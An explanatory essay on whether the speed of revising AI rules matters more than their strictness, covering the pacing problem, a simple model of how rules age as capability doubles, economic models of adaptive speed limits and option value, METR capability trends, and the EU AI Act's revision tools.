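# Does the speed of revising AI rules matter more than their strictness?

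## Speed and strictness as two separate properties of a rule

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence choose how strict their rules are and how quickly they can change them. In practice, stricter rules tend to be slower to change. Legislatures write demanding statutes slowly and seldom amend them, while agencies and companies issue lighter guidance and pledges that they can rewrite in weeks. Much of the argument over AI law is therefore about whether strict rules that change slowly work better than lenient rules that change quickly.

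The argument starts from the fact that AI systems change within months, while statutes take years. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer models have since far exceeded that figure. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in June 2024. ChatGPT was released about halfway through that period.

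In 2011, the legal scholar Gary Marchant used the term "pacing problem" for this mismatch between fast-moving technology and slower legal and ethical oversight. Tekla Emborg, in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), adds that the public now takes up new products faster too. Facebook needed four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT needed two months, so legislatures have less time to act before millions of people rely on a product. Emborg sees two ways to close the gap, speeding up oversight or slowing down the technology, and concentrates on oversight because EU legislators control it more directly. But a strict rule can itself slow the technology. If developers must obtain approval before releasing a model, they cannot release models faster than the regulator approves them.

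### The Collingridge dilemma

An older difficulty underlies the pacing problem. David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at the University of Aston, described it in 1980. While a technology is young, a society could still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of leaded petrol. Today everyone knows the harms, but changing the car would mean changing the many other things that depend on it.

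Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would never solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and undo at little cost. Applied to law, this is the basic case for rules that a government can revise fast. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser make it for AI in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*. They argue that a legislature gets more than one attempt, so it doesn't have to choose between acting now on poor information and waiting until it is too late. They recall that the authorities of the early railway age worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles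 an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. The first AI rules may well target the wrong danger too, and how soon a government can redirect them would then matter most.

Croy makes two objections to this argument, that easy correction costs money and that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend on it. The costs include monitoring staff for regulators and, for firms, the work of relearning the rules after each change. If nobody in 1908 could foresee the pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of a programme to monitor it either. Without some ability to predict, there is no reason to prefer the correctable option.

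The other reason is that correcting a rule does not correct the technology. An agency might tighten its conditions for publishing AI models within a week, yet it could not recall a model whose files people had already downloaded. Fast revision therefore helps much more with ignorance about a technology than with its entrenchment. Collingridge seems to have seen this, since Genus and Stirling report that he gave correctability the same standing as other remedies, including keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. The legal equivalent of that tolerance for error is a safety margin, meaning how far AI capability can grow after a government sets a rule before the rule stops being adequate. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) similarly recommends rules with built-in updating as the default for emerging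 technologies, but treats extreme risks separately, through planning for scenarios before they occur. The difference between fast revision and a safety margin would show most in a capability jump, a sudden rise in what AI systems can do that is larger than the recent trend predicted.

### What the terms mean

Stringency is how much a rule demands or forbids, counting enforcement as well as the text, so a ban that no agency enforces is lenient. *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) describes a range of options, from threatening to regulate, through duties to disclose information and changes in who pays when something goes wrong, to prohibitions backed by fines, sometimes with exceptions or licences. The paper, written for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, treats stringency mainly as an influence on innovation. Studies of environmental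 rules have often found an inverted U: very weak rules create paperwork without changing what firms do, stricter ones push firms to innovate, and beyond some point the costs outweigh the gains or firms leave the market. Meyers and de Streel doubt that anyone can locate that point for digital rules, which pursue privacy, competition, security and other aims that no single number can measure.

Iteration speed is how quickly a government can change a rule, and have the change take effect, once a reason to change it appears. This definition does not depend on how strict the rule is. Carbon markets and carbon taxes show that the two properties are independent, because authorities can adjust the price on emissions as they watch how firms respond, whether the price is high or low.

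Regulatory lag is the time from a change in the technology to the date an adjusted rule applies. It has four parts: the time it takes to notice the change, to decide that the rule should be revised, to enact the new version, and for firms to comply with it. Different legal tools shorten different parts.

| Tool | What it shortens | What stays slow or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Nothing by default, though it can contain reporting duties and review dates that help with noticing and deciding | Enacting, which takes a full legislative procedure; transition periods then lengthen compliance |
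| Agency rule | Enacting | Noticing; the agency can also change only what the statute lets it change |
| Guidance | Enacting, and complying where firms were unsure what the rule required | Any problem that the wording of the rule does not reach |
| Voluntary commitment | Deciding and enacting, since a company amends its own document; noticing, inside the company | Noticing by the government; no law obliges the company to comply |

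The EU has its own kind of agency rule, the delegated act, which lets the Commission change non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Verfassungsblog's article recommends wide use of delegated acts for AI but acknowledges that this reduces democratic legitimacy, because the elected Parliament and the member states' Council do not actively approve each change. Parliament and the Council can still object to a delegated act before it takes effect, and they can revoke the Commission's power. Meyers and de Streel warn of a different risk with guidance, which can become rules that firms must follow in practice even though no legislature passed them.

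Noticing gets the least attention of the four parts, and none of these tools automatically shortens it. Governments often learn what an AI system has done only if its developer tells them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in the EU's duty to report AI incidents. It illustrates the danger of underreporting with two cases from 2026. The first, in May, involved RubyGems, a library of shared code for programmers. In the second, in June, an intruder breached an Australian government health portal. An agency that could rewrite its rules overnight would still have a long lag if it heard of such events months later.

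### Four combinations

Since the two properties are separate, a regime can combine them in four ways, and each has a real example.

The EU AI Act is the standard example of a strict rule that is slow to change. American drone law is similar. It tightly limits flying, and for years regulators relaxed those limits through individual exemptions while leaving the general rule unchanged. Voluntary commitments in the United States are an example of lenient rules that can be changed quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these documents, a developer explains how it will manage risks as its models improve, and it can revise them whenever it likes.

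The original question leaves out the other two combinations. Chinese measures on AI and American export controls on advanced chips are strict and fast because officials revise binding rules without waiting for a new statute. Online lending in China during its boom years was lenient and slow, as the authorities let platforms grow under few rules and intervened late. A government without the staff, information or legal power to step in quickly will also be lenient and slow, though advocates of a light touch often promise that it can act later if trouble appears. Regulatory sandboxes in financial technology are a mixed case. They let selected firms test products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A sandbox can be lenient and quick to adjust for its participants while the law outside it stays the same.

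Strict rules don't have to be slow to change, but they often are, partly because they are hard to agree on. The Regulatory Review observes that regulatory consensus is hard to reach and that institutions tend to favour stability over revision, so rules persist even when evidence points to a change. When firms invest, they also want to know what the law will require of them, and the more a rule demands, the more an unexpected revision costs them.

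### Which way the revisions go

The speed of revision doesn't show whether changes tighten, loosen or postpone a rule, so the direction of revision needs a separate record. An agency that amended its AI rule three times in two years, widening an exemption each time, would score very well on iteration speed even though the rule got weaker as AI systems became more capable. Postponement can also mislead, because all the requirements stay in the text but firms need not meet them until the new date.

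Thibault Schrepel, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam who published a study of eight EU digital laws in 2026, expects quick revision to correct both rules that are too strict and rules that are too lax. He argues that a law that is slow to change keeps its original strictness, because relaxing a statute takes as much legislative effort as passing it and politics favours the status quo. A law that officials can only tighten will drift towards over-regulation, and one that they can only relax risks capture by industry.

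The AI Act fits this picture poorly. In autumn 2025 the Commission announced plans to revise the Act before all of it had come into force. According to The Regulatory Review, commentators linked the decision to pressure from the Trump administration to loosen the rules on large American companies. A slow, strict law proved open to fairly quick revision once powerful actors wanted it. Meyers and de Streel note, however, that the wish to simplify EU rules began inside Europe and predates that administration. They also advise suspicion when large incumbents ask for deregulation and smaller, younger firms oppose it. Whatever the motives, the speed of a revision does not show that anyone learned something about the technology.

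### Measuring how adaptive a law is

Schrepel made a serious attempt to measure the capacity for revision. He examined eight laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024: the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Data Act, the Data Governance Act, the Chips Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers the computer systems of financial firms. He assessed each against 14 criteria in four groups.

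The monitoring criteria cover whether regulators must collect data on the law's effects, whether they receive it in real time, and whether it is machine-readable. Most of the laws impose some duty to monitor, but only the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, comes close to meeting the other two criteria. Under the other laws, regulators mostly receive periodic reports, or notices of serious incidents after 24 to 72 hours. A second group of criteria, on triggers, covers whether a law defines indicators that should prompt a change, sets a fixed timetable for reviews, and makes reviews compulsory. Nearly all the laws schedule reviews, typically every three to five years. Few define indicators; the Chips Act and the AI Act do, but the others mostly leave it to the Commission to judge what is appropriate.

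To assess adaptation, Schrepel asks how a law can be changed, in which areas the Commission can act without the legislature, which parts of the law can be changed, and whether changes may tighten the rules, relax them, or both. He finds that six of the eight laws put no material limit on what a revision may cover, and he counts this as a strength. This helps the scope of revision more than its speed, because the Commission can propose any amendment under the review clauses, but an amendment to a core definition must go through the same legislative procedure as the original law.

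The criteria on institutional learning cover who may start a revision, whether some body has the task of proposing changes, and whether the law requires consultation and an impact assessment. In all eight laws, only the Commission can formally initiate a revision, which Schrepel regards as a bottleneck. Most of the laws create new boards and agencies without giving them the task of proposing changes based on experience. The AI Act is the exception. It has three bodies that contribute to its revision, and it provides for reviews at several intervals. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) cites Schrepel's earlier work for the judgement that the Act is potentially among the most adaptive of the EU's digital laws.

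That verdict seems at odds with the Act's reputation as slow and strict. The main limit of any such index is that it records only which provisions a law contains. A law could meet all 14 criteria and never change, or change often and for the worse, and its score would be the same. To find out whether revisions improve outcomes, somebody has to write down what the drafters expected and check it later. *Evidence-First Regulation* proposes doing this through scheduled, non-binding reviews that compare the assumptions behind a rule with its results.

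Regulators can count incidents and compliance costs, but as Schrepel acknowledges, they cannot observe the companies that a rule deterred people from founding. He suggests surveying entrepreneurs about abandoned projects, running experiments in sandboxes, and comparing jurisdictions that regulate the same technology more and less strictly.

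## A model of how rules age, and what economic theory adds

A simple model illustrates how a rule's safety margin and the speed of its revision interact. All its numbers are assumptions. Suppose that AI capability doubles every d months. A government sets a rule that stays adequate until capability has grown by a factor of m, the rule's safety margin. Every L months, the government resets the rule by bringing into effect an adjusted version that restores the full margin, measured from AI capability on that date.

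Capability needs d × log2(m) months to grow by a factor of m, where log2(m) is the number of doublings in m (three, for a margin of 8). From then until the next reset, the rule is exposed. The exposed share of time is

max(0, 1 − d × log2(m) / L)

which is zero whenever the reset comes before the margin has run out.

If capability doubles every four months, a strict, slow rule with a margin of 8 and a reset every 36 months lasts for three doublings, or 12 months, then falls short for the other 24, or 67% of the time. A lenient, fast rule with a margin of 2 and a reset every six months lasts four months and falls short for two, or 33% of the time. If capability doubles only once a year, the strict rule lasts exactly 36 months and the lenient one 12, so neither ever falls short, and the lenient rule has the advantage of being less burdensome.

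| Rule | m | L (months) | Exposed if d = 4 | Exposed if d = 12 | After a fourfold jump just after a reset (d = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, slow | 8 | 36 | 67% | 0% | Holds for 4 months, then fails for 32 |
| Lenient, fast | 2 | 6 | 33% | 0% | Fails at once, for 6 months |
| Strict, fast | 8 | 6 | 0% | 0% | Holds for 4 months, then fails for 2 |
| Lenient, slow | 2 | 36 | 89% | 67% | Fails at once, for 36 months |

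Margin and speed can substitute for each other, but the margin needed grows exponentially with the time between revisions. To avoid all exposure on a steady trend, a rule needs L/d doublings of margin. If d is four months, a rule that the government resets every six months needs one and a half doublings, a margin of about 2.8. A rule reset every 36 months needs nine doublings, a margin of 512. Its drafters would have to write something adequate for systems 512 times as capable as any they had seen, and it is hard to imagine such a rule that isn't close to a ban.

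### When capability jumps

Suppose capability rises fourfold, or two doublings, overnight, just after the government has reset both rules. The strict rule has room for one more doubling, so it holds for four months and then fails for the next 32. The lenient rule had room for only one doubling, so it fails at once, but the government replaces it after six months.

Which outcome is worse depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose each doubling of margin costs k a month in delayed products and compliance work, and each exposed month causes harm h. If the rule is inadequate at any point in the first three months after the jump, add a one-time harm H that nobody can undo later, such as the release of a dangerous model's files for anyone to copy.

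Over the 36 months after the jump, the strict rule carries three doublings of margin, which cost 108k, and is exposed for 32 months, so its total cost is 108k + 32h. The lenient rule carries one doubling, which costs 36k. It is exposed for 16 months (the first six, then two in each of the next five cycles) and also incurs H, so its total cost is 36k + 16h + H. The strict rule is therefore cheaper if H exceeds 72k + 16h. If an exposed month costs five times as much as a month of one doubling (h = 5k), that threshold equals the cost of about 30 exposed months.

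That threshold applies if the jump is certain. If the jump has a 10% chance of happening and the steady trend continues otherwise, the strict rule has the lower expected loss only when H exceeds 720k + 124h. People who disagree about how strict AI law should be may agree about the harm but disagree about how likely a sudden jump is.

Margin therefore matters more than speed when harm is early and irreversible, because no revision arrives in time to prevent it. When harm accumulates month by month, speed matters more, because each revision stops the harm for a while.

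The timing of the jump favors the strict rule, though. If the jump comes s months after a reset, the strict rule holds for only 4 − s months more, so it avoids H only if the jump falls within the first month of its three-year life. By the second year, the rule has no margin left. To withstand a fourfold jump at any moment, a rule needs a margin of L/d + 2 doublings. That means 11 doublings (a factor of 2,048) with a 36-month interval, but only three and a half (a factor of about 11) with a six-month interval. So even against sudden and irreversible harm, a generous margin gives little protection unless the government keeps renewing it.

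### What the model takes for granted

The model's most doubtful assumption is that at every reset officials know what AI systems can do, know which rule would be adequate, and adopt it. The early railway authorities could have revised their rules every month and still neglected the boilers. If every second reset of the lenient rule fails to produce an adequate rule, the successful resets are 12 months apart and the rule's exposure rises from 33% to 67%, the same as the strict rule's exposure when all its resets succeed.

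Firms can also influence how rules are revised. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates a market in which firms learn where a rule's limits lie, competitors imitate them, and regulators revise the rule using noisy information. When the simulated rules were fixed and precise enough for software to apply, a measure of how much conduct clustered at the legal boundary rose from 0.367 to 0.411. The same measure for the signals that regulators can see rose more, from 0.281 to 0.403. The simulation doesn't estimate any real market, but it shows that frequent revision can go wrong when regulators base the next rule on evidence partly produced by firms' adaptation to the last one. The paper concludes that simply updating a rule differs from designing one that resists gaming.

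Revision is also free in the model, so Croy's objection that correction costs money applies, but this cost is easy to add. The lenient rule needs five more resets than the strict one over 36 months, so if each reset costs r, the strict rule becomes cheaper once H exceeds 72k + 16h − 5r. The model also resets rules on a fixed schedule, whereas a real government may act early after a shock or miss a deadline. Finally, a rule in the model is either adequate or inadequate, although most real rules become less effective gradually.

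The model also assumes that capability is a single number with a constant doubling time, and that it grows at the same rate regardless of the rule. But a strict rule that slowed the technology would lengthen d.

### How fast capability doubles

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The figure measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can run on its own. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and can be scored automatically.

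*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period and about 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, which is close to the assumed four months. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, the strict rule is exposed 64% of the time and the lenient rule 28%. At 196 days, the strict rule is exposed 46% of the time and the lenient rule never.

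The doubling time seems to be more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger experts were the ones who attempted the harder tasks, but the data were insufficient to test for this possible bias.

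A more basic doubt is whether each doubling of task length is an equal step in capability, as the model assumes when it counts margin in doublings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If a legislature set a margin of 8 in these units, AI systems could use it up far sooner or far later than planned.

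d is not constant either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and attributed that acceleration to reasoning models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, expected progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Evidence from later in the year suggests that progress sped up instead. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its base models predict unseen code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's assessment that capabilities at Anthropic were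 advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times.

If a doubling of that kind cut d from four months to two, the strict rule in the model would be exposed 83% of the time and the lenient one 67%. Revising every six months would no longer count as fast. An acceleration that begins after a reset is even worse, because drafters will have set the margin for the old pace and cannot correct it until the next reset.

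Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks badly overstate progress on real work. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI, he finds that the task lengths estimated from the METR trend at an 80% success rate are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary jobs and that AI agents do worse on messy ones.

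The right value of d probably depends on what a rule is for. A rule about automated hacking has to keep up with what a model can do on well-defined problems with many attempts, which is roughly what METR's tasks test. Naam's slower trend is probably the better guide for a rule about AI in hospitals or offices. Measurement is a growing problem in either case, because a regulator has to know how far capability has grown to know how much of its margin remains. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

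### Learning by waiting and learning by deployment

The ageing model assumes that officials know how dangerous the technology is. A few economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology while it is still learning about the danger. In their models, the best speed depends on where that knowledge comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology whose risks society learns about over time. The published version concludes that the best path of adoption is gradual and typically convex, meaning slow at first and faster later. While the danger is unknown, each additional sector that adopts adds to the damage if the news turns out to be bad, but the case for restraint weakens as time passes without bad news.

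In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Rapid growth raises the benefits, but it also raises the damage a mistake would do, which makes it more valuable to learn about the risks before adopting the technology widely. The model does not include foreign rivals, so it does not address the common argument that a country must adopt a fast-improving technology quickly or fall behind.

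In this model, unregulated firms adopt AI at the wrong pace because they do not bear all the damage they may cause. A uniform rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises the policy conclusion as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

The analysis changes if knowledge comes from use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, consider a regulator that can reduce its uncertainty through experiments such as beta testing and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Economists' usual remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the harm it imposes on others. The tax fails in their model because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. An optimistic developer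 releases its system while a worried one facing the same tax holds back, although the systems may be equally dangerous.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether an algorithm may go straight to the public or must undergo a supervised trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to approve release or order withdrawal. In their model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society, provided the trial is informative and withdrawal is still possible when it ends.

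*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) places Joshua Gans's 2025 article in *Economic Policy*, on how learning about harms affects the best rate of AI adoption, in the same branch. If people learn about harms through deployment, holding a technology back also holds back the evidence about it, so caution has a bigger downside than in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. People learn about real AI systems in both ways. Some failures appear only when millions of people use a product, and others come to light through months of laboratory work before anyone outside has used the system.

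### Adaptive speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning in one model. At each date a firm chooses the level of a technology, meaning how far to develop or deploy it. The level can never fall, which represents irreversibility. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Higher levels increase society's gain from a good technology and its loss from a bad one. Information arrives as the level rises and as time passes, and the firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.

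The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is. If society's payoff is v, the firm's payoff is g(v), where g is an increasing convex function with g(0) = 0. For example, the firm might keep every gain but bear only half of every loss, or it might capture a disproportionate share of the largest gains. The regulator can tax or subsidise any path the firm might take, or prohibit it with an infinite tax. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the firm learns or what the firm wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

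An adaptive speed limit is a ceiling on the level at each date. The firm can choose any level up to the ceiling without paying anything, but it may not exceed the ceiling. The regulator moves the ceiling as it learns. It finds the right ceiling by working out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

Their first theorem is that this ceiling gives the best worst-case guarantee over all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have. No policy can guarantee a better result than direct control, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Under the ceiling, a better-informed firm never leaves society worse off than direct control would. A firm that stays below the ceiling does so because it has seen bad news or wants to keep the option of stopping. Since it tolerates more risk than society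 does, any restraint it finds worthwhile is worthwhile for society too. For example, a developer whose private tests go badly can hold back even if the regulator never sees the results.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its policy. A policy is time-consistent if, at every later point and whatever has happened so far, no alternative would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can fail this test. The firm may speed up or stop strategically to influence future policy. The policy may guard against possibilities that events have since ruled out, or the regulator may lose the incentive to follow through once the technology reaches a higher level. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust in the sense of the first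 theorem. A government can therefore adopt it without having to bind its successors.

In the ageing model's terms, an adaptive speed limit is both strict and fast, because it prohibits outright and changes with every new piece of information. But the theorems assume a regulator that can observe the technology's level, enforce the ceiling perfectly and revise it at no cost, so regulatory lag is zero. Real governments lack much of this. The theorems also assume the regulator wants what is best for society, so time-consistency addresses the temptation to change course on new evidence but not pressure from lobbyists. The guarantee is for the worst case, and another policy could do better on average. A ceiling alone also could not speed up a firm that was more cautious than society.

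Irreversibility also means that the regulator can raise the ceiling or hold it still, but can never push the technology back below the level it has already reached. If officials learn that the ceiling was too high, the most they can do is freeze it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the ceiling should be, who should decide and how to monitor it. In June 2026, they judged the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

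AI developers have begun to discuss something similar. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing limits on loss. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could make its systems more capable at that stage while staying within the limit. The promises would also be voluntary, whereas proposals for legal limits on capability growth would make such ceilings binding.

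Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating a model of a given capability, which adds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance. A slower pace spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the danger of advancing unchanged and adds to the danger of operating, unless safety research lowers both in the meantime.

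Gan asks when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a maximum delay. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows 12 months of delay, so development can take at most 30 months. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety research, if that research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy.

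When the two promises are compatible, Gan's preferred policy is to do the safety research first and then repeat the original development path. In one version, at the lowest productivity of safety research for which the guarantee holds, the risk of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. At full speed, with the assumed productivity, the risk is 75%. The percentages rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these units. A more robust result is that a late pause cannot repair a breach of the ceiling that has already happened.

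### Option value and the case for waiting

The same ideas about learning can also support waiting to pass a law. In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) borrows from finance the concept of a real option, which is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. When the future is uncertain, that right has value, and a company that invests today gives it up. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option, so a new rule should be worth at least as much as the flexibility it gives up. In his view, when technology gets ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

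He adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, in addition to consumer protection law, product recall powers and court cases. He admits that firms experience the regulator's option as uncertainty and will sometimes support legislation to end it. He answers the objection that some risks are too grave for delay by arguing that speculative risks are a federal matter, unsuited to hurried state laws, and that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks.

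Waiting does little harm only if a later law can still do what an earlier one would have done. While a legislature waits, companies keep training and releasing models, so it can still regulate later but may no longer be able to stop something. Koh and Sanguanmoo find the option value in restraint by developers, because holding a technology back today preserves the possibility of halting it later. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, start from the pacing problem as Rinehart does but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts now to maximise the government's options.

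A small calculation, again with assumed numbers, shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a technology is dangerous with probability p and would then do harm D, which a law passed now would prevent. If the technology is safe, the law wastes c before the legislature repeals it. If the legislature waits until it knows the truth, a late law can still prevent a share r of the harm. The expected loss is (1 − p) × c from acting now and p × (1 − r) × D from waiting. If a late law can prevent all the harm (r = 1), waiting loses nothing and Rinehart is right however large D is. With a 10% chance of danger and r at 90%, acting now is better only if D exceeds 90 times c. If a late law can prevent none of the harm, acting now is better once D exceeds nine times c.

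Revision speed affects the model through c. A mistaken statute in force for ten years wastes far more than a mistaken rule that an agency can withdraw in six months, so the case for waiting is strongest when a law would be hard to change. It is weaker for rules that can be revised quickly, and weakest for duties to report incidents and test results, which cost comparatively little and provide the detection Rinehart wants. But detection helps only if there is still time to act on the findings.

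## The EU AI Act: strict rules overtaken while they were being written

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by purpose. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring. Systems for recruitment, exam marking and other sensitive uses counted as high-risk, and their makers would have to meet a list of requirements before selling them. Makers of chatbots and some other systems would only have to ensure people knew they were dealing with a machine, and most remaining systems would bring no new duties.

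The drafters avoided tying these categories to any one technique. *Adaptive Regulation* (Schrepel, 2026) describes this as an attempt at "future-proof" law, with wording broad enough to cover kinds of AI not yet invented. The approach failed with ChatGPT because a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same model can suggest a diagnosis, write a poem and produce software, and under the draft those uses carried different levels of risk. The company that trained the model could not tell which level applied to it, because its customers chose the use later.

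The European Parliament responded by adding a chapter on general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the model's developer, however customers use the model, and are heavier for the most capable models. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Schrepel seems to overstate the change in calling the new chapter a replacement of the Act's architecture, since the categories based on purpose survived and a company that sells recruitment software still has to check whether it falls under them. The chapter covers what those categories miss, above all dangerous capabilities such as skill at hacking, which a model has before anyone decides what to use it for. But Schrepel is right that even a generous reading of the 2021 draft would not have produced these duties. Broad wording can cover a new technique, but it could not fix a scheme that assumed each system had one purpose.

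The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a regulatory lag of 32 months from ChatGPT's release. Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines for another year. It therefore took 44 months until the adjusted rule could be enforced. Only 20 of those months passed before the Act entered into force, and the other 24 were transition periods that the legislators chose. METR measured a doubling time of 4.3 months for the length of task that AI can complete. At that rate, the length would double about ten times in 44 months.

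Schrepel also argues that the repair succeeded only because the Act was still a draft in November 2022. If legislators had already adopted it, he thinks, its structure would have been set before general-purpose models mattered commercially. Whether adoption has that effect depends partly on the Act's tools for revision.

### The tools for revising the Act

| Tool | What it can change | How long it takes | Use so far |
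|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Uses on the high-risk list, the compute threshold, and details of documentation and assessment; not the bans or the definition of an AI system | Drafting and consultation, then normally three to six months for objections | High-risk list unchanged at the May 2026 review |
| Annual review of the bans and the high-risk list | Nothing directly; it can prompt a delegated act or a proposal for new legislation | One year on paper; nearly 22 months for the first | Once, in May 2026 |
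| Four-year reviews | Nothing directly; they cover new areas for the high-risk list, supervision and then the whole Act | First reports due in August 2028 and August 2029 | Not yet |
| Code of practice | How developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties; not the duties themselves | 11 months from the Act's entry into force to the first code | In use since August 2025 |
| Compute threshold | Which models carry the duties for systemic risk | A delegated act, or a Commission decision about a single model | Still at its original level in September 2026 |

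Delegated acts are the quickest way to change the binding text. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if the use belongs to one of eight areas, such as education or law enforcement, and is at least as risky as those already listed. It can remove a use if the risk is no longer high and overall protection would not fall. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend this by three more, under terms they restated in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The wait is shorter if both declare early that they will not object. Otherwise the objection period alone may last six months, as long as the entire revision cycle of the lenient, fast rule in the ageing model. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, Schrepel calls the process slow in practice and often politicised.

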